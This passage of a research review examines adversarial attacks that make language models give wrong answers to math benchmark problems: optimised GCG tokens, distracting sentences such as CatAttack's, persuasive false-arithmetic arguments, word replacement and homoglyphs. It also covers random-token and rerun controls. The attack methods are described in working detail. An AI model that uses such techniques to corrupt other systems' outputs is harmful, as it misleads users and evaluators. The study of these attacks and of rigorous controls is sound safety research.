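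Distance alone may not be the main obstacle. Fort inserted up to thousands of random tokens between the attacked activations and the target, and the attack lost no strength over the first 100, then weakened slowly. But those tokens were fixed and unrelated to the target. In a math solution, the model writes the intervening text itself, and if the calculation is correct, every line makes the correct number more likely. An insertion that makes 42 the top prediction right after the question may not change the answer once the model has written 300 tokens of correct arithmetic ending in 17.

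A short insertion is unlikely to dictate a whole solution. With 20 tokens, Cherepanova and Zou got Vicuna-7B to produce 91% of target texts of up to ten tokens, and Llama-2-7B to produce 71%. For targets of more than 22 tokens, success fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama. They suggest that the insertion mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model continues from what it has just written.

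That continuation can also help the attacker. One early misreading of the problem could lead an otherwise careful solution to the answer 42, so one or two tokens might be enough, fewer than the bit count suggests. Results on next-token control therefore don't set a minimum or maximum for the number of tokens needed to change a math answer.

The definition carries over easily. A wrong answer $y$ is reachable for a problem $q$ within $k$ tokens if some insertion of at most $k$ tokens makes the model finish its reasoning with $y$. An experiment could sample pairs of problems and wrong answers, search at each length from one token upwards, and record the shortest insertion that works on complete solutions. The search must exclude insertions that contain the target number or an instruction to state it. As with Bhargava and colleagues' figures, the result would be a lower bound on what is reachable.

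## How often do searched-for changes alter answers on math benchmarks?

Few published experiments test this directly by searching for real, unreadable tokens, inserting them next to a GSM8K, MATH or AIME problem, and checking the number a model gives after its own reasoning. The closest are the GCG attacks by Chen and colleagues, which cover only GSM8K and small models. Most of the evidence comes from adding readable sentences to a problem or changing its words. Such changes are easier to find, but they can also change the correct answer. A grader that still uses the old answer will then mark a correct solution wrong.

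### Optimised tokens

Chen and colleagues' insertions of up to five tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 15 to 16 points each. These drops equal 38% of Llama's correct answers but 21% of the distilled model's, so at least those shares of correct answers became wrong. Both models are far weaker than the ones that now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so we can't infer how often five tokens would change a strong model's answers.

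One reason for the shortage is the amount of computation required. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which uses GCG for jailbreaks, describes it as infeasible to aim the search at an answer that follows the reasoning, because the reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens. Its attack targets the first words of the reasoning instead.

*AdvJudge-Zero* searches for short token strings on all three benchmarks, but it attacks judge models, which read a finished solution and immediately reply "Yes" or "No". The search builds strings of one to seven tokens from the judge's likely next tokens and keeps those that turn a "No" into a "Yes". In one test, a string replaced the whole solution. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of the wrong answers could be made to pass as correct with at least one of the strings found. In a second test, the strings followed a complete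 but incorrect solution, which is more like adding tokens to an intact math problem. The average success rate was then 58.1% on a specialised judge called Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges. The strings evidently have much less influence when they follow a full solution than when they replace it.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* comes closer to the direct test, because it adds GCG tokens to GSM8K problems and lets the models reason in full. The attack is meant to waste computation by making the reasoning longer. For each problem, the researchers ran 1,000 GCG steps to find ten tokens to put after it. They attacked two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion), using 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from Orca-Math, another set of grade-school problems.

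The loss has three parts. The first rewards tokens that make the model reproduce a very long solution, the second rewards words such as "Wait" that open a new line of reasoning, and the third penalises the markers that end the reasoning and the reply. Since the target solution can have up to 3,000 tokens, the first part counts only the 1% of them that depend most on the prompt. When this part was used alone, the Llama model's reasoning averaged 1,100 tokens with that selection and 660 when every token counted. A search for wrong answers might use the same selection to target a whole solution that ends in the wrong number, without having to force every word of it.

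These are the results with greedy decoding:

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 70% → 92% |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 82% → 88% |
| Llama-8B, Orca-Math | 344 → 1,575 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen-7B, Orca-Math | 379 → 1,459 | 86% → 88% |

As intended, the attack made the reasoning three to nine times as long, but it also made the models more accurate on GSM8K. Each problem counts for 2 percentage points, so the last three changes in accuracy are only one to three problems and could easily be chance. The Llama model gained 11 problems. It got only 4 wrong with the suffix, so at most 4 of the 35 it had originally solved flipped from right to wrong, a rate of 11% or less. With sampled decoding, its accuracy rose from 75% to 90%.

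The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning helped, but the choice of target solution probably mattered too. They had produced the long target solutions with a prompt that asks for a thorough, analytical explanation. When they used the Llama model's ordinary solutions as targets, the attack still increased the reasoning to 1,695 tokens, but accuracy reached only 80%. The search may have made the model work more carefully as well as write more. These suffixes would have scored as highly effective in an experiment that measured success by how much the output changed, although they corrected more answers than they spoiled.

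### Irrelevant sentences

CatAttack is the best-known attempt to find text that makes reasoning models fail at math. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short additions that would work on any problem and that a person would ignore. Their target was DeepSeek-R1, but R1 writes long reasoning before every answer, so testing thousands of candidates on it would have been slow and expensive. They searched on DeepSeek V3, a weaker model from the same company that doesn't reason at length, and then tried the successful prompts on R1.

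The search adapts PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one language model keeps rewriting prompts for another, and uses no gradients. An attacker model, GPT-4o, receives a problem, its correct answer and a record of earlier failed attempts. It adds words before or after the problem, checks whether the revision has changed the meaning, and corrects it if so. V3 then answers the revised problem, and a judge model compares the answer with the reference. The cycle repeats until V3 gets the problem wrong, for up to 20 rounds.

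| Stage | Problems remaining |
|---|---|
| Sampled from several math collections | 2,000 |
| V3 solved the original | 1,618 |
| V3 failed on a revised version | 574 |
| R1 also failed on that version | 114 |
| People judged that the revision had kept the meaning | about 68 |
| People's own solution differed from the model's answer | about 55 |

The last two rows follow from Rajeev and colleagues' percentages, 60% and then about 80%. The search led V3 to a wrong answer on 35% of the problems it had solved, though the search had up to 20 attempts at each problem. One in five of the prompts that worked on V3 also led R1 to a wrong answer, and one in two did so for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Rajeev and colleagues don't report whether R1 could solve the original problems, so the revisions may not have caused some of its 114 failures.

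Human review found that 40% of the revisions that fooled R1 had changed what the problem meant, even though GPT-4o was told to leave the problem intact and checked its own work. A study of automated attacks without such a review could overstate their success by a similar proportion.

Rajeev and colleagues took three additions from the surviving prompts, choosing ones that didn't refer to any particular problem. They tested them on 225 new problems from the nine sources of NuminaMath, a large collection that includes GSM8K and competition problems. They ran each problem six times with and without the additions and reported how many times higher the error rate was with them. The percentages for single sentences in the table below are the models' normal error rates multiplied by these figures.

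| Text added after the problem | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | about 2.8% |
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | about 2.6% (1.7×) | about 5.5% (1.94×) |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | about 1.5% (1.0×) | about 3.5% (1.24×) |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | about 3.0% (2.0×) | about 3.5% (1.24×) |
| Any of the three succeeds | 4.5% (3.0×) | 8.0% (2.83×) |

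The abstract reports an increase of more than 300% in wrong answers. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or three more wrong answers per hundred problems. The new rate is three times the original, which is an increase of 200%. The 4.5% also counts the attack as successful on a problem if any one of three sentences works. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run, three runs with no added text could produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems, assuming independent errors. The equivalent for the distilled model is about 8%. The combined scores are therefore weak evidence that the sentences had any effect, and the rates for single sentences are more informative.

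Those rates don't support the claim that made the paper famous, that the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. No single sentence more than doubled either model's error rate. If the results columns follow the order the paper lists the sentences in, the remark about cats had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's error rate by less than one percentage point.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack* used the remark about cats as a baseline, so it serves as an independent retest. With greedy decoding on GSM8K, the Llama model's accuracy was 70% without the remark and 72% with it, and the Qwen model's was 82% without it and 84% with it. Accuracy never changed by more than 3 points across both models, both datasets and both ways of decoding. Fifty problems are too few to detect an increase in errors from, for example, 2% to 4%, but they are enough to rule out a large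 effect on these models. Both tests used models from early 2025 or before, so neither measures how current models respond.

CatAttack also provides little evidence about the three usual benchmarks. Rajeev and colleagues list error rates by source, which seem to be shares of the whole sample because they add up to the distilled model's 8%, so the 0.5% for GSM8K would be a single problem. The problems from AIME and its qualifying contests, which are grouped as one source, produced no errors.

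The sentences changed the length of the replies more often than they changed the answers. R1's reply was more than twice as long as the original in 16.2% of cases, and the distilled model's was in 32.5%. Some replies would be this much longer even without the sentences, since the length of a sampled solution varies from run to run.

The advice about saving money can be relevant to the problem it is added to. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends \$25,000 to open a store, has monthly expenses of \$1,500 and takes 10 months to recover the cost. Her monthly revenue is therefore \$4,000, from \$2,500 of profit and \$1,500 of expenses. With the advice added, the model answered \$4,625. This would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her profit and used the other 80% to pay back the cost, because 2,500 / 0.8 = 3,125, and 3,125 + 1,500 = 4,625. The model seems to have read the advice as one of the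 problem's conditions. Most people would probably ignore it, but adding the same sentence to a geometry problem would be a much cleaner test of whether irrelevant text changes the answer.

### Sentences that suggest an answer

The question about 175 doesn't change the correct answer, but it isn't irrelevant, because it suggests a number. In one of the paper's examples, a triangle has sides of 86 and 97, and the correct length of the third side is 61. R1 found this in 2,346 tokens without the added question. With the question, it produced 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem suggested an answer of around 175, and gave 175. This is closer to deference than to distraction, since a model that can't finish a calculation may use the suggested number as its best evidence.

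Rajeev and colleagues call this type of addition the most effective on every model. Their results support this for R1, but the savings advice was more effective on the distilled model. A fixed 175 is also a poor hint for most problems because it is often far from any plausible answer. An attacker who chose a believable wrong number for each problem would probably do better, but would need a separate insertion for each one.

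Two years earlier, *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could accept a wrong answer even when adding two one-digit numbers, after reading a text that argued for it. An attacker model wrote these texts from a prompt that contained a correct question, a gap, and a false conclusion such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked for an argument to fill the gap. The researchers then put the argument into a new prompt that ended just before the result, and kept it if the model under attack completed the sum with the chosen wrong number.

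In one successful argument, the first step was 2 + 2 = 4, the second was 4 = 5, and the conclusion was 2 + 2 = 5. The method found attacks that worked on every model tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 wrote the most effective arguments, and the Claude models were the most resistant. Larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more robust than smaller ones.

In tests with 1,000 arguments generated by a PaLM 2 model, getting the models to give a chosen number was almost as easy as causing any error. For some kinds of argument, every successful argument produced the chosen number. Larger errors tended to be easier to cause than small ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the text merely made the models calculate less carefully.

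The high targeted success is weaker evidence of control than it would normally be, because the added text states the target answer and includes an argument for it. The experiment measures how easily a model can be led to repeat a confident false claim, which Freeman and colleagues link to sycophancy, the tendency to repeat what a user asserts. Their prompts also left no room for reasoning between the argument and the sum. Using the same attack on a model that first works through the addition would be a different and probably harder test.

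### Replaced words

Much larger effects come from studies that edit the problem itself. *MSCR* (2025) changes one word at a time. The name stands for multi-source candidate replacement, since the possible replacements for each word come from three sources:

- words whose embeddings in the attacked model are close to the original word's embedding;
- synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words;
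- words that BERT, an older language model trained to fill gaps in text, considers likely in that position.

The program tries the replacements one at a time and has the attacked model solve each new version of the problem. It moves to the next word when it runs out of replacements and stops at the first wrong answer, which a commercial model then has to confirm. The search needs the attacked model's embedding table but no gradients. Replacements from WordNet and BERT apply to every occurrence of the word, so changing "one word" can mean several edits.

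The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, and the share of the originally correct answers that this drop represents.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Share lost | MATH-500 accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4% → 75.6% | 20% | 93.0% → 79.2% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.7% → 68.2% | 27% | 92.8% → 78.6% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.1% → 57.5% | 31% | 81.2% → 63.2% | 22% |
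| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% → 54.8% | 42% | 83.2% → 61.6% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.9% → 36.0% | 58% | 76.2% → 49.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.9% → 65.4% | 30% | 57.6% → 45.0% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.0% → 47.7% | 43% | 30.6% → 6.6% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.1% → 77.8% | 21% | 92.0% → 75.0% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.7% → 75.5% | 23% | 89.8% → 70.4% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.5% → 63.8% | 32% | 81.4% → 56.2% | 31% |
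| Gemma-2-27B | 92.7% → 59.7% | 36% | 68.3% → 39.0% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% → 53.1% | 42% | 47.0% → 11.6% | 75% |

Larger models in a family usually lose a smaller share of their correct answers. Every model loses fewer percentage points on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. But Llama-3-8B originally solves so few MATH-500 problems that its 24-point drop amounts to 78% of its correct answers, compared with 43% on GSM8K. For strong models, the two benchmarks give similar results.

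Many of the published edits leave the problem's meaning unchanged, such as replacing "Josh" with "he", writing "carla" without a capital, or putting an underscore before "to". The resulting mistakes often look like ordinary errors. In one case, the edit only removed the capital from the first word of the problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then correctly listed the proper divisors of 220 but added them up to 220 instead of 284. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and each new version was another chance for a random error, so some of these errors might also have appeared in repeated runs of the original problem.

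Other edits change the problem. In one GSM8K question, Josh buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. The house is then worth \$200,000, and his profit is \$70,000. *MSCR* changed "by 150%" to "to 150%", which makes the house worth \$120,000 and turns the profit into a loss of \$10,000. Gemma-3-27B answered \$65,000, which is wrong for both versions, but a correct answer to the new version would not match the answer key either. Another edit turned "less than" into "less Ethan", which is ungrammatical, although a reader can still guess what it should say.

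*MSCR* gives a hint of how common such changes are. It tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o on GSM8K with the questions edited to fool Gemma-3-27B, without searching for new edits. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.5% for o3 and from 96.3% to 79.1% for GPT-4o. The same edits had lowered Gemma's accuracy by 20.3 points. If the other questions in the test were unedited, the edits made o3 lose about three-quarters as many correct answers as they made Gemma lose.

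Repeated tries can't explain this, because nobody chose the edits based on o3's mistakes. Either o3 shares most of the weaknesses of a much smaller model, or many of the edits changed the correct answer. The second seems more likely, because o3 otherwise solves 97% of GSM8K. On MATH-500, o3 lost 6.8 points, 40% of Gemma's loss of 17, so fewer of those edits may have changed the correct answer. Solving a random sample of the edited questions by hand would show which explanation is right.

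Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, report even higher rates. Their attack, Adaptive Greedy Local Search (AGLS), replaces verbs and plural nouns throughout a problem, using suggestions from BERT. At the end of each clause, it compares the new text with the original. If the two differ too much, it chooses a more likely replacement next, and if they are still very similar, it chooses a less likely one. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals. The study mainly concerns software that rewrites a user's prompt before a model answers it, since an attacker could exploit that step.

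On GSM8K, AGLS flipped 68% of GPT-4o's correct answers, 91% of GPT-4's and 89% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On MathQA, another set of word problems, it flipped 31%, 29% and 17%. But the GSM8K results look unreliable because the models did so badly before the attack. GPT-4 solved only 27.5% of the unedited problems and Gemma-2-9B only 12.5%, whereas *MSCR* measured 90.8% for Gemma-2-9B on the same benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B also got exactly the same score as Llama-3.1-70B. The models may have had to answer without reasoning, or the grading program may have missed many correct answers.

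The sample size is also in doubt. The study reports using 1,000 questions per dataset, but every accuracy on GSM8K is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 questions. In that case, GPT-4 solved 11 questions before the attack and 1 after it, and the 91% represents 10 flipped answers out of 11. In a comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's accuracy on a set of math problems before the attacks was a more believable 72.3%. AGLS flipped 61% of the correct answers, and eight older attacks flipped between 28% and 54%.

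Even if the measurements were sound, we wouldn't know whether the edits changed the meaning of the problems. AGLS checks meaning only with a similarity score, which is unreliable for math problems. Replacing "bought" with "sold", or "hours" with "minutes", can change the correct answer while the score stays high. Without a human check like the one Kumar and colleagues used, we can't tell how many of the changed answers are wrong.

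### Lookalike characters

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Replacing a character with its homoglyph changes the tokens a model receives, although a person reading the problem may see no change. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) uses homoglyphs to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots.

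Simple character replacements mostly failed. ChatGPT and Gemini could repair well-known textbook questions even when nearly every character had changed, probably because the questions were in their training data. The researchers exploited this by changing a detail of a familiar question, such as the capacity of a jug, and writing the new detail with a homoglyph that people can read but the models don't recognise. The models then filled in the original number and solved the textbook version.

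Alexander and colleagues tried homoglyph substitutions on 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course and eventually fooled both ChatGPT and Gemini on all of them. This took an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, so at least one question needed no homoglyph. They give no accuracy for the unedited questions.

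These edits change the problem on purpose, but they don't always change its answer. One problem is to decide whether a full 8-gallon jug and two empty jugs of 5 and 3 gallons are enough to measure 4 gallons. When a lookalike 6 replaced the 8, Gemini still started with 8 gallons. The answer is yes in both cases. With 6 gallons, one can fill the 5-gallon jug, fill the 3-gallon jug from it, and pour those 3 gallons back into the large jug, which still holds 1 gallon. Gemini's steps were wrong for the new problem but its final answer was right, so a benchmark that graded only final answers would have recorded no change.

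In other cases the answer does change. The researchers replaced the first 1 in the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … with a character that looks like a 7, and ChatGPT treated it as a 1 that hadn't displayed properly and solved the usual problem. When they replaced all the 1s this way, ChatGPT interpreted the character as π, factored it out and used the right method, so more edits made the attack weaker. These failures come from misreading a character. Converting unusual characters to standard ones before they reach the model might prevent many of them. They are poor evidence about how well a model reasons when it has interpreted a problem correctly.

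### The results side by side

The rows below differ in model, number of attempts per problem and counting method, so they don't show which attacks are stronger.

| Study | Change and access | Models and problems | Result | Is the correct answer unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 5 GCG tokens before the problem; white-box | Two small models with written reasoning; GSM8K | Accuracy 40.7% → 25.3% and 77.3% → 61.4% | Almost always |
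| *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* | 10 GCG tokens after the problem, aimed at length; white-box | Two distilled models; 50 GSM8K problems | Accuracy 70% → 92% and 82% → 88% | Probably |
| Rajeev and colleagues, cats | One sentence; black-box | R1 and a distilled model; 225 mixed problems | Errors 1.5% → 1.5% and 2.8% → 3.5% | Yes |
| Same study, savings advice | One sentence; black-box | Same | Errors 1.5% → 2.6% and 2.8% → 5.5% | Arguable for problems about money |
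| Same study, "around 175" | One sentence; black-box | Same | Errors 1.5% → 3.0% and 2.8% → 3.5% | Yes, but it suggests a number |
| Freeman and colleagues | A persuasive argument; black-box | PaLM 2, GPT and Claude models; one-digit sums | Chosen errors almost as easy to cause as any error | Yes, but it argues for a wrong sum |
| *MSCR* | One replaced word; outputs and embedding table | 12 open models; GSM8K and MATH-500 | 20–58% of correct answers lost on GSM8K, 15–78% on MATH-500 | Not always |
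| Zhang and colleagues (AGLS) | Several replaced words; black-box | 9 models; GSM8K and MathQA | 40–91% of correct answers flipped on GSM8K, 17–81% on MathQA | Unknown; similarity score only |
| Alexander and colleagues | A reworded question and about 3 lookalike characters; black-box | ChatGPT and Gemini; 69 discrete mathematics questions | Both fooled on every question; no clean accuracy | Often not, by design |

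## How much of the effect would random tokens or repeated runs produce?

A changed answer is weak evidence that a search has found tokens with an unusual effect, because a model's answer sometimes changes when someone inserts arbitrary tokens or reruns the same prompt. Researchers have to measure how often each happens before they can attribute the remaining changes to the search.

### Why one flipped answer proves little

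Suppose that a random five-token string flips the answer to a certain problem 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of $m$ independent strings flips it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^m$$

The chance that at least one random string appears to work is 33% for 20 strings, the number of attempts that CatAttack allowed per problem, and 98% for 200. Someone who tries 200 strings and publishes the one that worked has shown almost nothing, because 200 random strings would nearly always include one that appeared to work.

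A try here means generating a complete solution and checking its answer. If GCG ranks its candidates by loss and checks the answer only at the end, the run counts as one try, however many token swaps it tested. If it checks the answer after each of 500 steps and stops at the first wrong one, the run counts as up to 500 tries. These tries are not independent, because successive strings differ by only one token. The formula assumes independence, so it overstates the chance of a lucky flip by an amount that is hard to know.

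An attack that must produce a specific wrong answer is less likely to succeed by chance. If random strings change the answer 2% of the time and one change in 20 lands on the chosen number, a random string succeeds 0.1% of the time, and there is an 18% chance that at least one of 200 strings succeeds. Chance success becomes more likely if the attacker picks the target after seeing which wrong answers come up.

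An average flip rate isn't enough to apply the formula to a whole benchmark. A 2% average could mean that every problem flips 2% of the time, or that 4% of the problems flip half the time and the others never do. With 200 strings per problem, nearly every problem would flip at least once in the first case, but only 4% would in the second. The reliable way to measure how many problems random strings flip is to give them the same number of tries on each problem.

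Picking the best universal trigger from many candidates can also overstate its effect. If 200 triggers each have a true flip rate of 2% and are tested on the same 100 problems, there is about a 96% chance that the best one flips at least six, assuming flips are independent. It would then appear at least three times as strong as it is, though it would flip only about two of 100 new problems.

### Controls that remove the luck

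A matched random control must use the same number and positions of tokens as the search, along with the same number of tries, banned tokens and rule for choosing the final string. If the search changes the answers to 30% of the problems and the best of 200 random strings changes 22%, the optimisation has added 8 percentage points. In practice the difference can be as small as 5 points, as it was between MATCHA's optimised tokens and random ones.

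Showing that random strings rarely change an answer requires testing many of them. If none of 300 strings changes an answer, the true rate could still be 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time.

Fresh reruns test whether the winning string has a repeatable effect. Under sampled decoding, the experimenter runs the prompt with and without the string, say, 50 times each, and leaves out the run that led to the string's selection. If the string won by luck, the model will answer wrongly about as often with it as without it. Under greedy decoding, a rerun mostly reproduces the same text and is less informative, so the experimenter can sample at a low temperature instead. A random string can also have a repeatable effect, so the experimenter still needs the random control to test whether the search was necessary.

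The decisive test of a universal trigger is its effect on held-out problems that were not used to search for triggers or choose the best one. The random control should use the same problems, since long insertions can lower accuracy whatever tokens they contain.

### What meaningless symbols do

Researchers have measured the effect of unoptimised insertions mainly in the hope of improving accuracy. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a long row of slashes between the system prompt and the question. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose for all six models, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024.

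Question marks had less consistent effects. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 from a separate comparison.

| Model | No insertion | Slashes | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.6% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.0% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.6% | 41.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 34.2% |
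| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues tried several lengths of each symbol and selected the best-performing length, so the table overstates the benefit of a typical row of symbols. Even at the best length, question marks lowered the accuracy of three models. On AIME 2024, Llama showed the opposite pattern, with slashes lowering its accuracy from 11.1% to 7.8% and question marks raising it to 13.3%.

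Some of these differences may be noise. Without any insertion, Llama-3.1-8B scores 35.4% on MATH-500 in this comparison, 41.8% in the main one and 43.0% in a third. That 7.6-point spread is larger than any change in the table from adding symbols.

Position had a much larger effect. In one test on MATH-500, baseline accuracy was 72.4%. It was 75.0% with the tokens just before the question, 69.6% with them at the start of the system prompt, and 51.2% with them at a random place in the input. An attack that inserts tokens in the middle of a problem could therefore lower accuracy by about 20 points without optimising them. But the test used long rows of symbols, and five tokens would probably do less damage.

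Shi and colleagues trace the gains to the model's first layer. The extra tokens take a little attention from the problem's own tokens and add nearly the same vector to each, which leaves fewer of the layer's internal values close to zero. The researchers suggest this change strengthens the representation of digits and operators. The explanation fits their finding that 55 repetitions of "he" also helped, but it doesn't predict which symbol will help which model.

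### Random embeddings

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) goes further and inserts random vectors. Its random soft prompts are 10 to 20 soft tokens whose numbers come from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the model's embedding table. The researchers put them in front of the prompt or at the end and used greedy decoding. These are the results for one random draw:

| Model and prompt format | GSM8K: none / front / end | MATH-500: none / front / end |
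|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.8% / 76.4% / 86.7% | 52.2% / 45.0% / 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.5% / 94.9% / 95.7% | 83.2% / 81.4% / 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain text | 84.2% / 84.3% / 54.1% | 72.2% / 71.6% / 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat template | 58.3% / 56.4% / 76.0% | 52.2% / 59.2% / 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, chat template | 37.5% / 67.0% / 50.6% | 34.4% / 63.4% / 51.0% |

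The last three rows are for base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Adding random vectors to the end of a plain-text prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter base model's GSM8K score by 30 points. With a chat template that the model had not learned to use, the same kind of insertion raised its score by 18 points, but this recovered only part of the drop caused by the template. An attack on such a model could therefore report a 30-point drop even if the search for adversarial tokens contributed nothing. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's score hardly changed, so a control measured on one model can't replace a control on another.

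The researchers compared 10, 15 and 20 vectors and reported the length they selected for each model and benchmark, which could make the gains look somewhat larger and the losses smaller. On AIME 2024, the choice of draw mattered more. One draw placed at the end of the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct from 10% to 20%, but the average over five draws was 13.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

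The mathematics of attention explains why vectors without content have any effect. In each attention head, a part of the model that weighs up the earlier tokens, the share of attention that goes to the $L$ random vectors is

$$w = \frac{L}{L + n\,e^{g}}$$

where $n$ is the number of real tokens so far and $g$ measures how strongly the head favours an average real token over an average random one. With 20 random vectors, 100 real tokens and $g = 0$, the random vectors get 17% of the attention. Once the text has grown to 1,000 real tokens, they get 2%. The random vectors therefore mainly affect the opening of a solution, where they can change which tokens are most likely and send the rest down another path. Any inserted tokens, optimised or not, compete for attention in the same way.

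*From Noise to Diversity* also includes a random control for three published methods that train soft tokens to improve a model's reasoning. The researchers replaced all the trained vectors with random ones, in the same number and positions, and measured accuracy on MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.1% for one method, fell from 74.1% to 73.8% for another, and rose from 72.9% to 73.7% for the third. On the 7-billion-parameter version, two of the methods lost a little over one point. Most of the apparent benefit of training came from inserting extra vectors, even random ones.

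Training one method with a learning rate 1,000 times higher cut accuracy to 4.2%, which shows that the model was not ignoring the vectors and that damaging soft tokens exist. Random draws did not find them, and even at four times the normal scale, random vectors left accuracy at about 74%. A search that reached 4.2% with real tokens would have lowered accuracy far more than this random control did. The controls matter most for attacks that lower accuracy by a few points.

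### Gradient-guided against random substitutions

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares optimised tokens with random tokens in the same positions. The optimised tokens come from HotFlip, an older relative of GCG. The program picks a fixed share of the positions at random, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for each, tests them, and keeps the best one if it makes the text less predictable to the model. For every replacement the program keeps, the control puts a random vocabulary token in the same position of the original text.

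The experiment used 300 passages from Wikipedia, four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. It measured the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens and scored how much the generated continuation changed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For GPT-2, it also compared internal representations. It did not include math problems or check answers.

| GPT-2 | Negative log-probability | Change in continuation |
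|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.92 | 0 |
| 5% of tokens replaced, random | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| 5% of tokens replaced, HotFlip | 5.38 | 0.25 |
| 30% of tokens replaced, random | 8.52 | 0.57 |
| 30% of tokens replaced, HotFlip | 11.03 | 0.64 |

HotFlip had a larger effect than random tokens on all six models at both rates. But random tokens raised negative log-probability 61% to 65% as much as HotFlip did, and changed the continuation 72% to 89% as much. Without the random-token control, the full effect would have been attributed to the attack.

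The control changes the same positions as HotFlip but draws one random token for each, whereas HotFlip chooses from 50 tested candidates. This difference probably explains much of the gap. When Chan and colleagues cut the shortlist to one candidate at the 30% rate, HotFlip reached only 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. A control that kept the best of 50 random tokens in each position would show how much the gradient adds to trial and error.

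These results support using the control, but they don't include a figure for math. A less predictable text or a different continuation can still lead to the right answer. The experiment also replaced parts of the text instead of inserting tokens.

### Running the same prompt again

Rerunning a model on the same prompts can also change its answers. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 30 AIME problems and solves each of the other 10 half the time. On average, it gets 25 right in the first run. In a second run with nothing inserted, an average of 2.5 of those 25 answers turn wrong and 2.5 of the 5 wrong answers turn right. Average accuracy stays the same, but 10% of the initially correct answers have flipped. An experiment that attacks only problems the model solved in a single earlier run will include these flips in the attack's success rate.

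Accuracy on a small benchmark is imprecise even without this selection. For $N$ problems and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for 30 AIME problems, 2.2 for MATH-500 and 1.4 for the GSM8K test set. Each AIME answer counts for 3.3 points, so a drop of three answers is about one standard error.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023. They changed only the random seed, which determines which tokens the software draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest variation on AIME and AMC. Sampling alone can't easily explain 15 points, because independent draws on AIME's 30 fixed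 problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. That figure may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Even 5 points is more than one AIME answer, which is worth 3.3 points.

One recommendation for small benchmarks is to average at least ten runs. Ten runs reduce sampling noise by a factor of about three, but the result still describes only the problems in that benchmark, and AIME 2024 has just 30. Settings also have to stay fixed, because changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved it by up to 8 points on AIME 2024.

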